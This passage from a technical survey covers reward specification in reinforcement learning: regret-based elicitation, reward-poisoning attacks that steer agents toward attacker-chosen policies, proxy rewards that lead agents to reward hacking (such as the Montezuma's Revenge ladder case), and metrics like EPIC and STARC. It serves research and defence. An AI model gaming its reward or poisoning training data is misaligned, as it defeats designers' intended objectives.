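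A designer who doesn't know the exact rewards can start with a range for each and narrow only the ranges that affect the decision. Regan and Boutilier (2009) developed a method for this in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. It assumes that the transition probabilities are known and that a user can answer questions about rewards.

The method needs a way to choose a policy while the reward is still uncertain. Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret. For each policy, find the possible reward function under which it has the highest regret. Then choose the policy for which this worst-case regret is lowest:

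minimise over π: max over R in 𝓡 of [ maxπ′ J_R(π′) − J_R(π) ]

where 𝓡 is the set of reward functions that are still possible and J_R is the expected return under R. If the result is δ, then no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whatever the true reward turns out to be.

Suppose the designer of the two-state example knows that staying gives 1 and going gives 0, but knows only that B gives between 0 and 2. Always staying has a worst-case regret of 8, since going would be worth 18 if B gave 2. Going at once has a worst-case regret of 10, since going would be worth nothing if B gave 0. Choosing randomly at the start, with a 4/9 chance of going, lowers the worst-case regret to 4.4.

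The more common maximin criterion chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return. Here that policy is always staying, which guarantees a return of 10, but the criterion doesn't account for how much return the agent could miss. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that in other problems the maximin policy may have to randomise and may even depend on the starting state.

The method narrows the ranges with bound queries, which are yes-or-no questions such as "Is the reward in B at least 1?" Each question splits a range in half. If the true reward is 1.1, four answers narrow the range to between 1 and 1.125, and the minimax regret falls to 0.11. Proving that staying is best takes three more questions, because 1.1 is close to the switching point of 1.111. If the true reward were 0.5, the first answer would be enough to prove that staying is best.

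When there are many rewards, a simple rule is to ask about the one with the widest range. Regan and Boutilier's better rule multiplies the width of each range by how often the agent would collect that reward, under either the current minimax-regret policy or the policy that would beat it by the most. Asking about a reward that neither policy collects can't reduce the regret, however uncertain the reward is.

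They tested the rules on 20 random processes with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 rewards to specify. With the better rule, the method found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100. There were no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. Asking about the widest range first cut the total width to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly.

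A second test, on sharing computing resources between two servers, had 90 states and 10 actions, giving 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 per cent of the pairs. When the policies came from the maximin criterion instead, the questions covered 68 per cent of them.

These results are good evidence that much of a reward function can stay vague, at least in small problems. But the answers came from a simulated user who never made a mistake, and real people may confuse a reward with its long-term value. For example, someone asked about the reward for going might include the later benefits of being in B. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this problem but leave it for later work. Exact minimax regret is also slow to compute in larger processes, though their faster approximation was off by well under 10 per cent on average.

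### Changing a reward on purpose

Someone who wants an agent to learn a particular policy has to replace the reward function with one for which that policy is optimal, preferably with the smallest possible change. When an attacker does this, it is called reward poisoning. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) study an attacker who edits the rewards in recorded experiences. The agent then estimates the decision process from these records and uses the estimate to plan.

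Since the region has flat sides, finding the smallest edit is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve exactly. Ma and colleagues also require the value of each target action to exceed that of every alternative by a fixed margin, so the agent has no ties to break.

When Q-values are stored in a table, the attack always has a solution. The attacker can choose any Q-values that are highest for the target actions, then use the Bellman equation to calculate the rewards that produce them. Xu used the same method to break ties.

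The cost depends on the action values. Let D be the most by which a target action trails the best alternative in any state, plus the required margin. Ma and colleagues prove that in the cheapest attack, the largest change to any reward lies between

(1 − γ)D/2 and (1 + γ)D/2

The lower bound has the same form as the safety threshold. The upper bound comes from raising the Q-values of the target actions by D/2, lowering those of the competing actions by D/2, and solving for the rewards. At γ = 0.9, the upper bound is 19 times the lower one. The smallest reward change that makes going as good as staying is 0.005, which equals the lower bound. For resting, the smallest change is 0.05, which lies between the two bounds.

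Zhang and colleagues find the same two limits for an attacker who alters rewards during Q-learning. In their example, an agent in a row of five states receives a reward of −0.1 per move and 1 for reaching the right end. The attacker wants it to walk into the wall at the left end. At γ = 0.9, the attack fails if every change is below 0.0069 and can succeed if changes above 0.132 are allowed.

Ma and colleagues measured the size of their attacks by the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the rewards. In one grid world, where the original rewards had a size of 21.61 by the same measure, a change of 2.64 was enough to send the agent along a different path. In another, where the original rewards had a size of 11.09, a change of 0.38 was enough to send it to a different goal. A change of 0.73 across 400 recorded rewards, which had an original size of 112.94, redirected a simulated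 vehicle to a new destination. These changes are small relative to the rewards, but the attacker knew the data and the learning method exactly.

### Processes that resist cheap changes

An attacker who tampers with rewards during learning may not have to change the reward at every step. In the two-state example, cutting the reward for staying to 0.98 makes going the best choice, and the attacker only has to intervene when the agent stays. Over many runs, the agent learns to go and the interventions become rare.

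Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, work out when reward poisoning is possible in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of features of each state-action pair. The agent learns over T episodes of fixed length. A process is attackable for a given target policy if an attacker can make every no-regret learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while changing the rewards by a total amount that grows more slowly than T. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

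Their test looks for new reward weights that make each target action better than its alternatives by the largest possible margin, ε∗, in every state the target policy visits. The new weights must leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged and stay within a size limit. The process is attackable if and only if ε∗ is positive.

If ε∗ is positive, the attacker needs to alter rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy. Under the altered rewards, a no-regret learner departs from it in a vanishing share of episodes, so the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than T. If ε∗ is not positive, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the process intrinsically robust. Any successful attack then requires an amount of tampering proportional to T, even if the agent uses a standard algorithm with no defences.

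Robustness is possible because rewards that share features cannot all change independently. Consider a single choice between three actions with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The third action's reward is always the average of the other two, so no choice of weights makes it better than both. In a tabular reward, each entry can change separately, so only the size limit can prevent an attack. If a cap on each reward change replaces that limit, the test gives the upper threshold that Zhang and colleagues found.

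The experiments used three standard control tasks. The attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards, a car to climb the hill opposite its target, and a pendulum to stay at a right angle. These tasks aren't linear MDPs, so the researchers trained a neural network to find features that made them approximately linear. The features varied between training runs, and the same task could be classified as attackable in one run and robust in another.

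The experiments used 100 learned versions for which the test predicted that the attack would succeed and 100 for which it predicted failure, with up to 20,000 episodes on each. Where the test predicted success, the agent adopted the target behaviour in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Where it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent of cases.

The test is therefore a useful predictor, but 7 to 12 per cent of attacks succeeded even where it predicted robustness. This robustness is also a property of the learned features rather than of the task, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to the original environment.

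### Teaching an acceptable policy

A designer may also change a reward for good reasons, such as keeping an agent away from a cliff edge. Often any policy that avoids certain actions is acceptable. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest reward change after which every nearly optimal deterministic policy avoids those actions. They also want the agent to do well under the original reward.

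When any of several acceptable policies will do, the smallest reward change that works can be smaller than the one needed to teach a particular policy, but it is much harder to find. Each acceptable policy has its own convex region of rewards, and there may be exponentially many of these regions. The researchers prove that finding the smallest change is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even finding a change within a large factor of the smallest is NP-hard.

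The problem becomes easy when actions affect only the immediate reward and not the next state. The designer can then treat each state separately, raising the reward of the best acceptable action and lowering the rewards of any competing actions that are too high. Suppose a forbidden action has a reward of 5, the best acceptable action has a reward of 3, and the acceptable action's reward must be higher by at least 1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of the squared changes, raises the 3 to 4.5 and lowers the 5 to 3.5.

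For other processes, Banihashem and colleagues propose a local search. It starts with the best acceptable policy under the original reward and estimates how much the reward must change to teach it. It then rules out one of that policy's actions, finds the best remaining policy, and switches to it if it gives a better balance between performance and the size of the reward change. The search can miss the best solution, but it never does worse than teaching the starting policy.

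They tested the search on three small grids, scoring each solution by the size of the reward change minus the agent's performance under the original reward, so lower was better. In one grid, the goals were worth 50, 10 and 5, and the designer had ruled out the action leading to the 50. Teaching the agent the best acceptable policy, which heads for the 10, scored 14.96. The search instead taught it to head for the 5, which took a much smaller reward change, and scored 3.82. In a grid where the agent had to keep off the grass, the search again chose a less valuable goal and scored 7.92, compared with 9.46 for teaching the best acceptable policy. In the third grid, which had a cliff, the search found no improvement, and both methods scored 1.59.

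## Small reward errors that produce very bad policies

The regret bound doesn't guarantee that a proxy reward that is off by 3 per cent will lose only about 3 per cent of the achievable return. It limits the loss to a multiple of the reward error, and in some processes even the best policy earns an average reward far below the largest reward. An error that is small relative to the largest reward can then exceed the most the agent could earn on average.

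In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) construct a three-state Markov decision process in which a small reward error produces a very bad policy. The error, which is easy to make, is to reward something that is useful only because of what it leads to.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Marklund and colleagues call the states the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. ("Terminal" here means wanted for its own sake. The process never ends.)

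In the common state and the instrumental goal, the agent can choose "stay" or "move". The common state gives a reward of 0. If the agent chooses "move" there, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1, and choosing "move" there takes the agent to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state. The agent aims to maximise the average reward per step.

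Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves takes 100 steps on average to leave the common state, then spends one step at each goal. It receives a total reward of 19 in every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better. Staying in the common state gives an average reward of 0 per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1 per step.

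Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 1 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal. Staying there earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, while always moving earns 21 in 102 steps, or 0.21 per step. The best policy for the proxy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst policy for the true reward. Any proxy reward above 0.198 at the instrumental goal has the same effect.

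Comparing the proxy with the true reward on the best policy's behaviour would hardly reveal the problem, because that policy spends only 1 per cent of its steps at the instrumental goal. Over all its steps, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.995.

### Why the regret bound is no comfort

For average rewards, the regret is at most twice the largest reward error. The proxy above differs from the true reward by at most 2, so the bound is 4, and the actual regret is 1.19.

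A smaller error is enough if it affects every state. Suppose the proxy is 0.6 too high at the instrumental goal and 0.6 too low in the other two states. Under the proxy, staying at the instrumental goal then earns −0.4 per step and always moving earns −0.402, so the agent stays. The regret is still 1.19, just under the bound, which is now 1.2.

An error of 0.6 is 3 per cent of the largest reward but more than three times the best average. With M = 2,000 and ε = 0.0001, the best average is still about 0.2 and an error of 0.6 still makes the agent stay, even though the error is only 0.03 per cent of the largest reward. To judge whether a reward error is small, a designer has to compare it with the differences between policies' average rewards.

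### How much confusion it takes

Marklund and colleagues describe the error as a mixture of reward and value. Here, the value V∗(s) of a state s is the expected total by which rewards from s onwards exceed the best average reward, if the agent acts optimally. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. At M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the terminal goal has a value of 19.8 and the instrumental goal 18.6. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, but it is one step away from a reward of 20.

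A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β, a number above 0 and up to 1, if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V∗

for some positive number c and some constant k, which allow for harmless scaling and shifting. At β = 0.1, the proxy gives 0.96 at the instrumental goal and 19.98 at the terminal goal, so it is nearly the proxy in the first example. The agent starts to stay at the instrumental goal once β exceeds about 0.06. In general, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M when ε is small and M is large.

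The main theorem says that no fixed degree of conflation is safe in every version of this process. For any positive β∗, if the proxy conflates reward and value to at least degree β∗, then every policy that is best for the proxy has a true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. Marklund and colleagues prove this for ε below β∗/3 and M above 9/β∗². These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. At β∗ = 0.1 they require M to exceed 900, but M = 20 is already enough when ε = 0.01. Slight conflation can still be harmless in a given process, as a degree of 0.05 is when M = 20 and ε = 0.01.

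Potential shaping rewards progress without this danger, because without discounting its bonus is zero whenever the agent stays put.

Using the optimal advantage, Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. But W. Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage.

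### The geometry

For average rewards, the fractions of time that a policy spends in each state replace the occupancy measure. In this process the achievable fractions form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0) for staying in the common state, (0, 1, 0) for staying at the instrumental goal, and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for always moving. The triangle is very flat because no policy can spend more than 1 per cent of its time at the terminal goal.

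As before, the best policy is the corner furthest in the direction of the reward vector, ignoring any constant that all the rewards share. The true reward vector points almost straight at the terminal goal because M is large. The best corner changes when the reward vector turns past the perpendicular to the edge between always moving and staying at the instrumental goal. This perpendicular also points almost straight at the terminal goal because the triangle is flat.

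At M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the angle between the reward vector and the perpendicular is just under 3 degrees. A larger M and a smaller ε make this angle even smaller. The value vector is 59 degrees from the reward vector, on the far side of the perpendicular, so adding a little of it to the reward vector moves the sum across the perpendicular.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a process sensitive in this way:

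- Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Both properties occur in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level. Finishing ends the game, so the agent can do it only once, but it can stand on the ladder for any length of time. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, which fits the theory.

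Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute and gradually extends the time. If the learned reward is given for each short success, and a cured patient leaves and produces no more reward, the policy that maximizes it may keep the patient repeating short exercises.

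The therapist example is hypothetical, and one game is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The theorem covers only the three-state process, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to later work. They also expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### How preference learning produces this error

Standard preference learning can cause this error even with unlimited data. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the method fits a reward by assuming that they choose the clip with the higher total reward with a probability that is a logistic function of the difference between the totals.

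To show what goes wrong, Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use the example of a robot looking for treasure in a grid, where people choose between two clips of the robot. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, both have a total reward of zero, so the method assumes that people choose at random. Real people would probably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer to the treasure.

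Marklund and colleagues therefore model people as judging a clip by its rewards plus the value V∗ of the state where it ends. If two clips start in the same state and last one step, the starting state's reward cancels, and the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The standard method has no term for value, so it fits this difference as a difference in reward. If such comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain, then with unlimited data the fitted reward equals V∗ plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

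In the three-state process with M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the fitted reward is 0 in the common state, 18.6 at the instrumental goal and 19.8 at the terminal goal. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets 18.6 per step, compared with 0.38 for always moving. Marklund and colleagues prove that the fitted reward leads to the worst policy whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

At ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.01. Pursuing the terminal goal is worthwhile only if M exceeds 1, so the method fails in almost every case where the goal is worth pursuing.

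One-step clips are the extreme case; with longer clips, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment still follows, but they prove this only for one-step comparisons. The result also depends on people judging clips by V∗, which requires them to know each state's value under the best policy. Van Roy describes a remedy that builds value into the choice model and learns both reward and value from the same choices.

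### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when a designer can choose a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never ranks two policies in the opposite order. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that π′ has a strictly higher return under the first reward and π has a strictly higher return under the second. Otherwise the two rewards are unhackable. Two policies can still have equal returns under one reward of an unhackable pair and different returns under the other.

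In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean and earns a true reward of 1 for each of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, since a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never has a lower true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

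Ignoring differences in importance between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the true rewards for cleaning the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable because it gives more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although the true reward for the attic and bedroom is 2.5.

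Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a designer can leave details out if together they matter less than any detail that stays in, but this rule can fail. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 0.9, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. The proxy reward is higher for cleaning the bedroom (1.5) than for cleaning the attic and kitchen (1), but the true reward is lower (1.5 versus 1.9). To be sure that an omission doesn't cause such a reversal, a designer has to compare all pairs of sets of rooms.

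These examples assume that the robot doesn't randomise. If it can, the proxy that omits the kitchen is no longer safe from hacking. Suppose again that each room is worth 1. A robot that has a 10 per cent chance of cleaning the attic and otherwise does nothing gets an expected proxy reward of 0.1, while one that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0. But the first robot's expected true reward is only 0.1, compared with 1 for the second.

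Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite MDP, two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Two reward functions are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other.

The proof uses the fact that returns are linear in the occupancy measure. If a policy gives every action a positive probability in every state, small changes to the policy can move its occupancy measure in any direction that the balance conditions allow. The occupancy measures with the same first return form a flat surface through this point, and so do those with the same second return. If the two surfaces differ, a small step in some direction between them gives a policy with one return higher and the other lower, so the pair is hackable.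 If the surfaces coincide, the two returns either always rise together or always move in opposite directions, and the second case also makes the pair hackable.

A non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. It can differ from the true reward only through changes that preserve this ranking, such as potential shaping and positive scaling. It can't simplify the true reward by giving equal value to policies that the true reward ranks differently.

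The theorem applies to any set that contains a policy and all sufficiently small changes to it. The policies within a fixed margin of the best return form such a set, so the theorem still applies if we consider only good policies. Nearly deterministic policies also form such a set.

### Finite sets of policies

However, if the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, such as the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues show that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. We can find one by gradually turning the reward vector towards its opposite, avoiding rewards that make all policies equal, until two policies that had different returns first become equal. The proxy is unhackable because no ranking has reversed at that point. It is not equivalent to the true reward because at least one ranking has become a tie.

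The original theorem required only two policies with different occupancy measures, which isn't enough. With only two policies, a tie between them makes all policies equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition by requiring that the occupancy measures not all lie on one line. The two-state example with "stay" and "go" fails this condition.

A simplification is an unhackable proxy that turns some rankings into ties and keeps every existing tie. Skalse and colleagues studied a process with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orders of these policies. In each of the 12, exactly one pair of policies can be tied without making all four equal, and the designer can't choose which pair. If a designer wants to ignore a particular distinction between policies, there may therefore be no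 reward function that does so.

### What hackability leaves out

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts any two policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, including policies that no learning algorithm would find. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward. This makes the pair of rewards hackable, even though the robot is very unlikely to discover this policy while learning to wash dishes.

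The definition also does not account for how much the agent loses. In the two-state example, raising the reward for resting to 0.995 makes the proxy hackable, but an agent that fully optimises it still stays and has no regret. The theorem therefore shows that nearly every proxy could mislead some optimisation process, but not how likely or how harmful this is. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only disagreements above some minimum size, or weighting them by how likely the agent is to encounter them.

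Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the proxy's best policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. By this test, resting at 0.995 is harmless, but the proxy that gives 1 at the instrumental goal is hackable. If the reference policy is to always move, that proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.995, yet switching to its best policy lowers the true average from 0.19 to −1.

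### Leaving out something that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model that isn't an MDP to study what happens when a proxy omits some of the things people care about. The world has L attributes, such as wealth or health, and people's utility rises with each of them. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so only some combinations are possible. The proxy includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. A robot gradually changes the world until the proxy reaches its maximum, or the proxy rises without limit.

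If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further and use the resource it saved to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. These two start at 2, the other two start at 6.8, and none can fall below 0. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement quality, utility rises from 17.6 to 20, its value when all four attributes are equal. If the system keeps shifting resources, utility then falls to 14.1, with diversity and well-being at 0.

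The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes can't fall below 0. The main theorem shows that, for any level of utility, every such proxy eventually pushes utility to that level or below if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result holds if and only if, for each level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. In other words, no attribute can keep rising at the expense of the others without utility eventually falling below that level.

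Diminishing returns are the typical reason. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if each attribute contributes separately to utility and resource use, each unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resource, and the utility from each further unit of resource shrinks towards zero. Without diminishing returns, an incomplete proxy can be harmless. If utility is 2a + b and a + b can be at most 10, moving resources from b to a always raises utility, so a proxy that includes only a can work well indefinitely.

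This result needs much stronger assumptions than the unhackability theorem but reaches a stronger conclusion. It shows that the agent will do harm, while the unhackability theorem shows only that there are two policies that the two reward functions rank differently. The most doubtful assumption is that every attribute competes for the same resource. If more diverse content also made users stay longer, the system would have an incentive to preserve diversity even though the proxy omits it.

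Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy matches the true utility of the others, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard to arrange when nobody can list the omitted attributes. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently adds the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

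### How much a reward would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information a safe proxy must contain if it rewards only outcomes. They assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other and of which outcomes the agent can bring about. The number of bits that the proxy must carry about the true reward is then at least

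(1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is needed because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many safe alternatives.

Suppose p is one in a million, the designer requires an average true reward of 0.5, and the average true reward plus half its standard deviation is 0.01 for an agent with a random objective. D is then 2.3 bits and the total is 2.3 million bits, or only about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get an impractically large total for a coding agent by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the proxy must cover millions or billions of them. For D to be that large, safe outcomes must be almost unimaginably rare. This is plausible if every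 sequence of future observations is a separate outcome with an independent reward, but much less so if people judge similar outcomes alike. A second version of the theorem lets outcomes within a group share a reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the total would still be impractically large, but they don't estimate how rare safe groups are.

They also point out that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they have seen it.

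## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

In the process with an instrumental and a terminal goal, a proxy that had a correlation of 0.995 with the true reward led to the worst possible policy. A useful measure of the difference between two reward functions would be small only when optimising one instead of the other does little harm.

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and score the agent's behaviour with the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. It takes a lot of computation, and a poor score may come from the training algorithm rather than the learned reward. A good score can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A and scores well, but if A later becomes unreachable,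 it goes to C, the user's last choice. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the reward functions directly.

### Why comparing the entries misleads

The simplest comparison is the Euclidean distance between the two reward vectors, the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that this distance can be large for rewards that rank all policies the same way and tiny for rewards that rank them in opposite ways.

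Suppose the two-state example includes the third action, "rest", which gives 0.5 and keeps the agent in A. The reward vector R is then (1, 0, 0.5, 1.1), with entries in the order stay, go, rest, B. The Euclidean distance between R and 100R is 155, although both order the policies identically. The best policy for 0.001R is the worst for −0.001R, but the distance between these two vectors is only 0.003.

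Potential shaping also makes the distance between reward vectors a poor guide to whether the best policy changes. Shaping with Φ(B) = 5 moves the vector by 4.5 without changing the ranking of policies, while the faulty sensor that records 1.12 in B moves it by only 0.02 and changes the best policy.

### Building a better distance

Potential shaping, redistribution of reward between next states, and positive scaling never change the order of the policies, so a distance between reward functions should ignore them and measure only the remaining difference. Skalse and colleagues call any distance built this way a STARC metric, short for "standardised reward comparison".

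Canonicalisation deals with shaping and redistribution. It replaces each reward function with one standard representative of all those that differ from it only in these two ways. One method is to pick any fixed policy π and compute

c(R)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) − V^π(s)

Here R(s, a) is the reward averaged over next states, so redistribution has no effect. Shaping lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s) in every state, which cancels the shaping terms in the reward. The result equals Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the gain from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Skalse and colleagues call this method value-adjusted levelling (VAL).

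In the example, let π be the policy of always staying, so that A is worth 10 and B is worth 11. The canonical values are

- stay: 1 + 9 − 10 = 0
- go: 0 + 9.9 − 10 = −0.1
- rest: 0.5 + 9 − 10 = −0.5
- B: 1.1 + 9.9 − 11 = 0

The shaped reward has the same canonical values. Going gives 4.5 under the shaped reward and B is worth 6, so the canonical value for going is 4.5 + 5.4 − 10 = −0.1.

Next, dividing the canonical vector by its length removes the scale. The length is √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51, which gives −0.196 for going and −0.981 for resting. For 100R, both the vector and its length are 100 times larger, so the result is the same. (A canonical vector of zeros stays as it is.)

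The last step is to halve the Euclidean distance between the two normalised vectors, which gives a value from 0 to 1. With the faulty sensor, going has a canonical value of 0.9 × 11.2 − 10 = 0.08, and resting still has −0.5. After normalisation these become 0.158 and −0.987, and the distance from the true reward is 0.18.

| Reward compared with R | Distance between entries | Canonical values (go, rest) | STARC distance | Worst-case loss |
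|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100R | 155 | −10, −50 | 0 | 0% |
| Shaped with Φ(B) = 5 | 4.5 | −0.1, −0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.12 in B | 0.02 | 0.08, −0.5 | 0.18 | 3.5% |
| 0.995 for resting | 0.495 | −0.1, −0.005 | 0.61 | 99% |
| −R | 3.1 | 0.1, 0.5 | 1 | 100% |

The worst-case loss is the largest drop in true return from switching to a policy that the other reward ranks at least as high as the current one. The table shows it as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns, which is 10 − 5 = 5.

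In the row for resting, an agent that fully optimises the altered reward still stays and has no regret. Under that reward, though, always resting has a return of 9.95, the same as an even mixture of staying and going. The mixture's true return is also 9.95, while resting's is only 5. An agent that switched from the mixture to resting would therefore lose 4.95 in true return with no change in its return under the altered reward.

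### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), came first and needs no transition probabilities. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are both random, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. The canonical reward is

R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

A higher potential in s lowers both R(s, a, s′) and m(s), so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. EPIC then samples transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution" and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

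EPIC samples next states at random, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function is not trained on such transitions, so its values there are arbitrary.

Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the environment. This keeps the comparison close to transitions that can occur, but one term in the formula still combines a state reachable from s with a state reachable from s′, even though the agent may be unable to move between them. Skalse and colleagues construct a process in which the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does. Two reward functions that are 0 on every possible step make all policies equally good, but the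 DARD distance between them is positive if they differ on impossible steps.

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes redistribution. Suppose only one action in one state gives a nonzero reward, which is 1 if the action leads to state C and 0.5 if it leads to state D. Swapping the two values never changes the order of the policies, whatever the transition probabilities, because in both cases the order depends only on how often each policy takes that action, with the same discounting. The EPIC distance between the original and swapped reward functions is still positive.

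The opposite error, a small distance between rewards that order policies differently, is more dangerous. In the two-state example, if we add 1,000 to both R and −R for choosing "go" and remaining in A, a transition that never happens, the two rewards still order the policies in opposite ways. But if the coverage distribution includes impossible transitions, the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance is close to 0.

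Gleave and colleagues did prove an upper bound on the regret of the best policy for one reward when the other is true:

regret ≤ 16K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward's entries, and K is larger if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the two best policies make. The bound holds in the example with the 1,000, but only because ‖R‖ is very large. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should instead be compared with the gap between the best and worst returns, and prove that EPIC does not bound regret relative to that gap.

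| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores | Shaping, scaling | Shaping, scaling | Shaping, redistribution, scaling |
| Needs transition probabilities | No | Yes, at least a model | Yes, or samples from them |
| Proven bounds on regret | Upper, relative to the size of the reward | None | Upper and lower, relative to the range of returns |

### What the STARC theorems guarantee

For any STARC metric d in a finite MDP, there are positive constants L and U such that

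L × d ≤ worst-case loss ≤ U × d

for every pair of reward functions, as long as the true reward does not give all policies the same return. The constants depend on the environment and the chosen metric, but not on the rewards. The upper bound rules out rewards that are close together but lead to a large loss. The lower bound rules out rewards that are far apart although no switch between policies could do much harm. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way.

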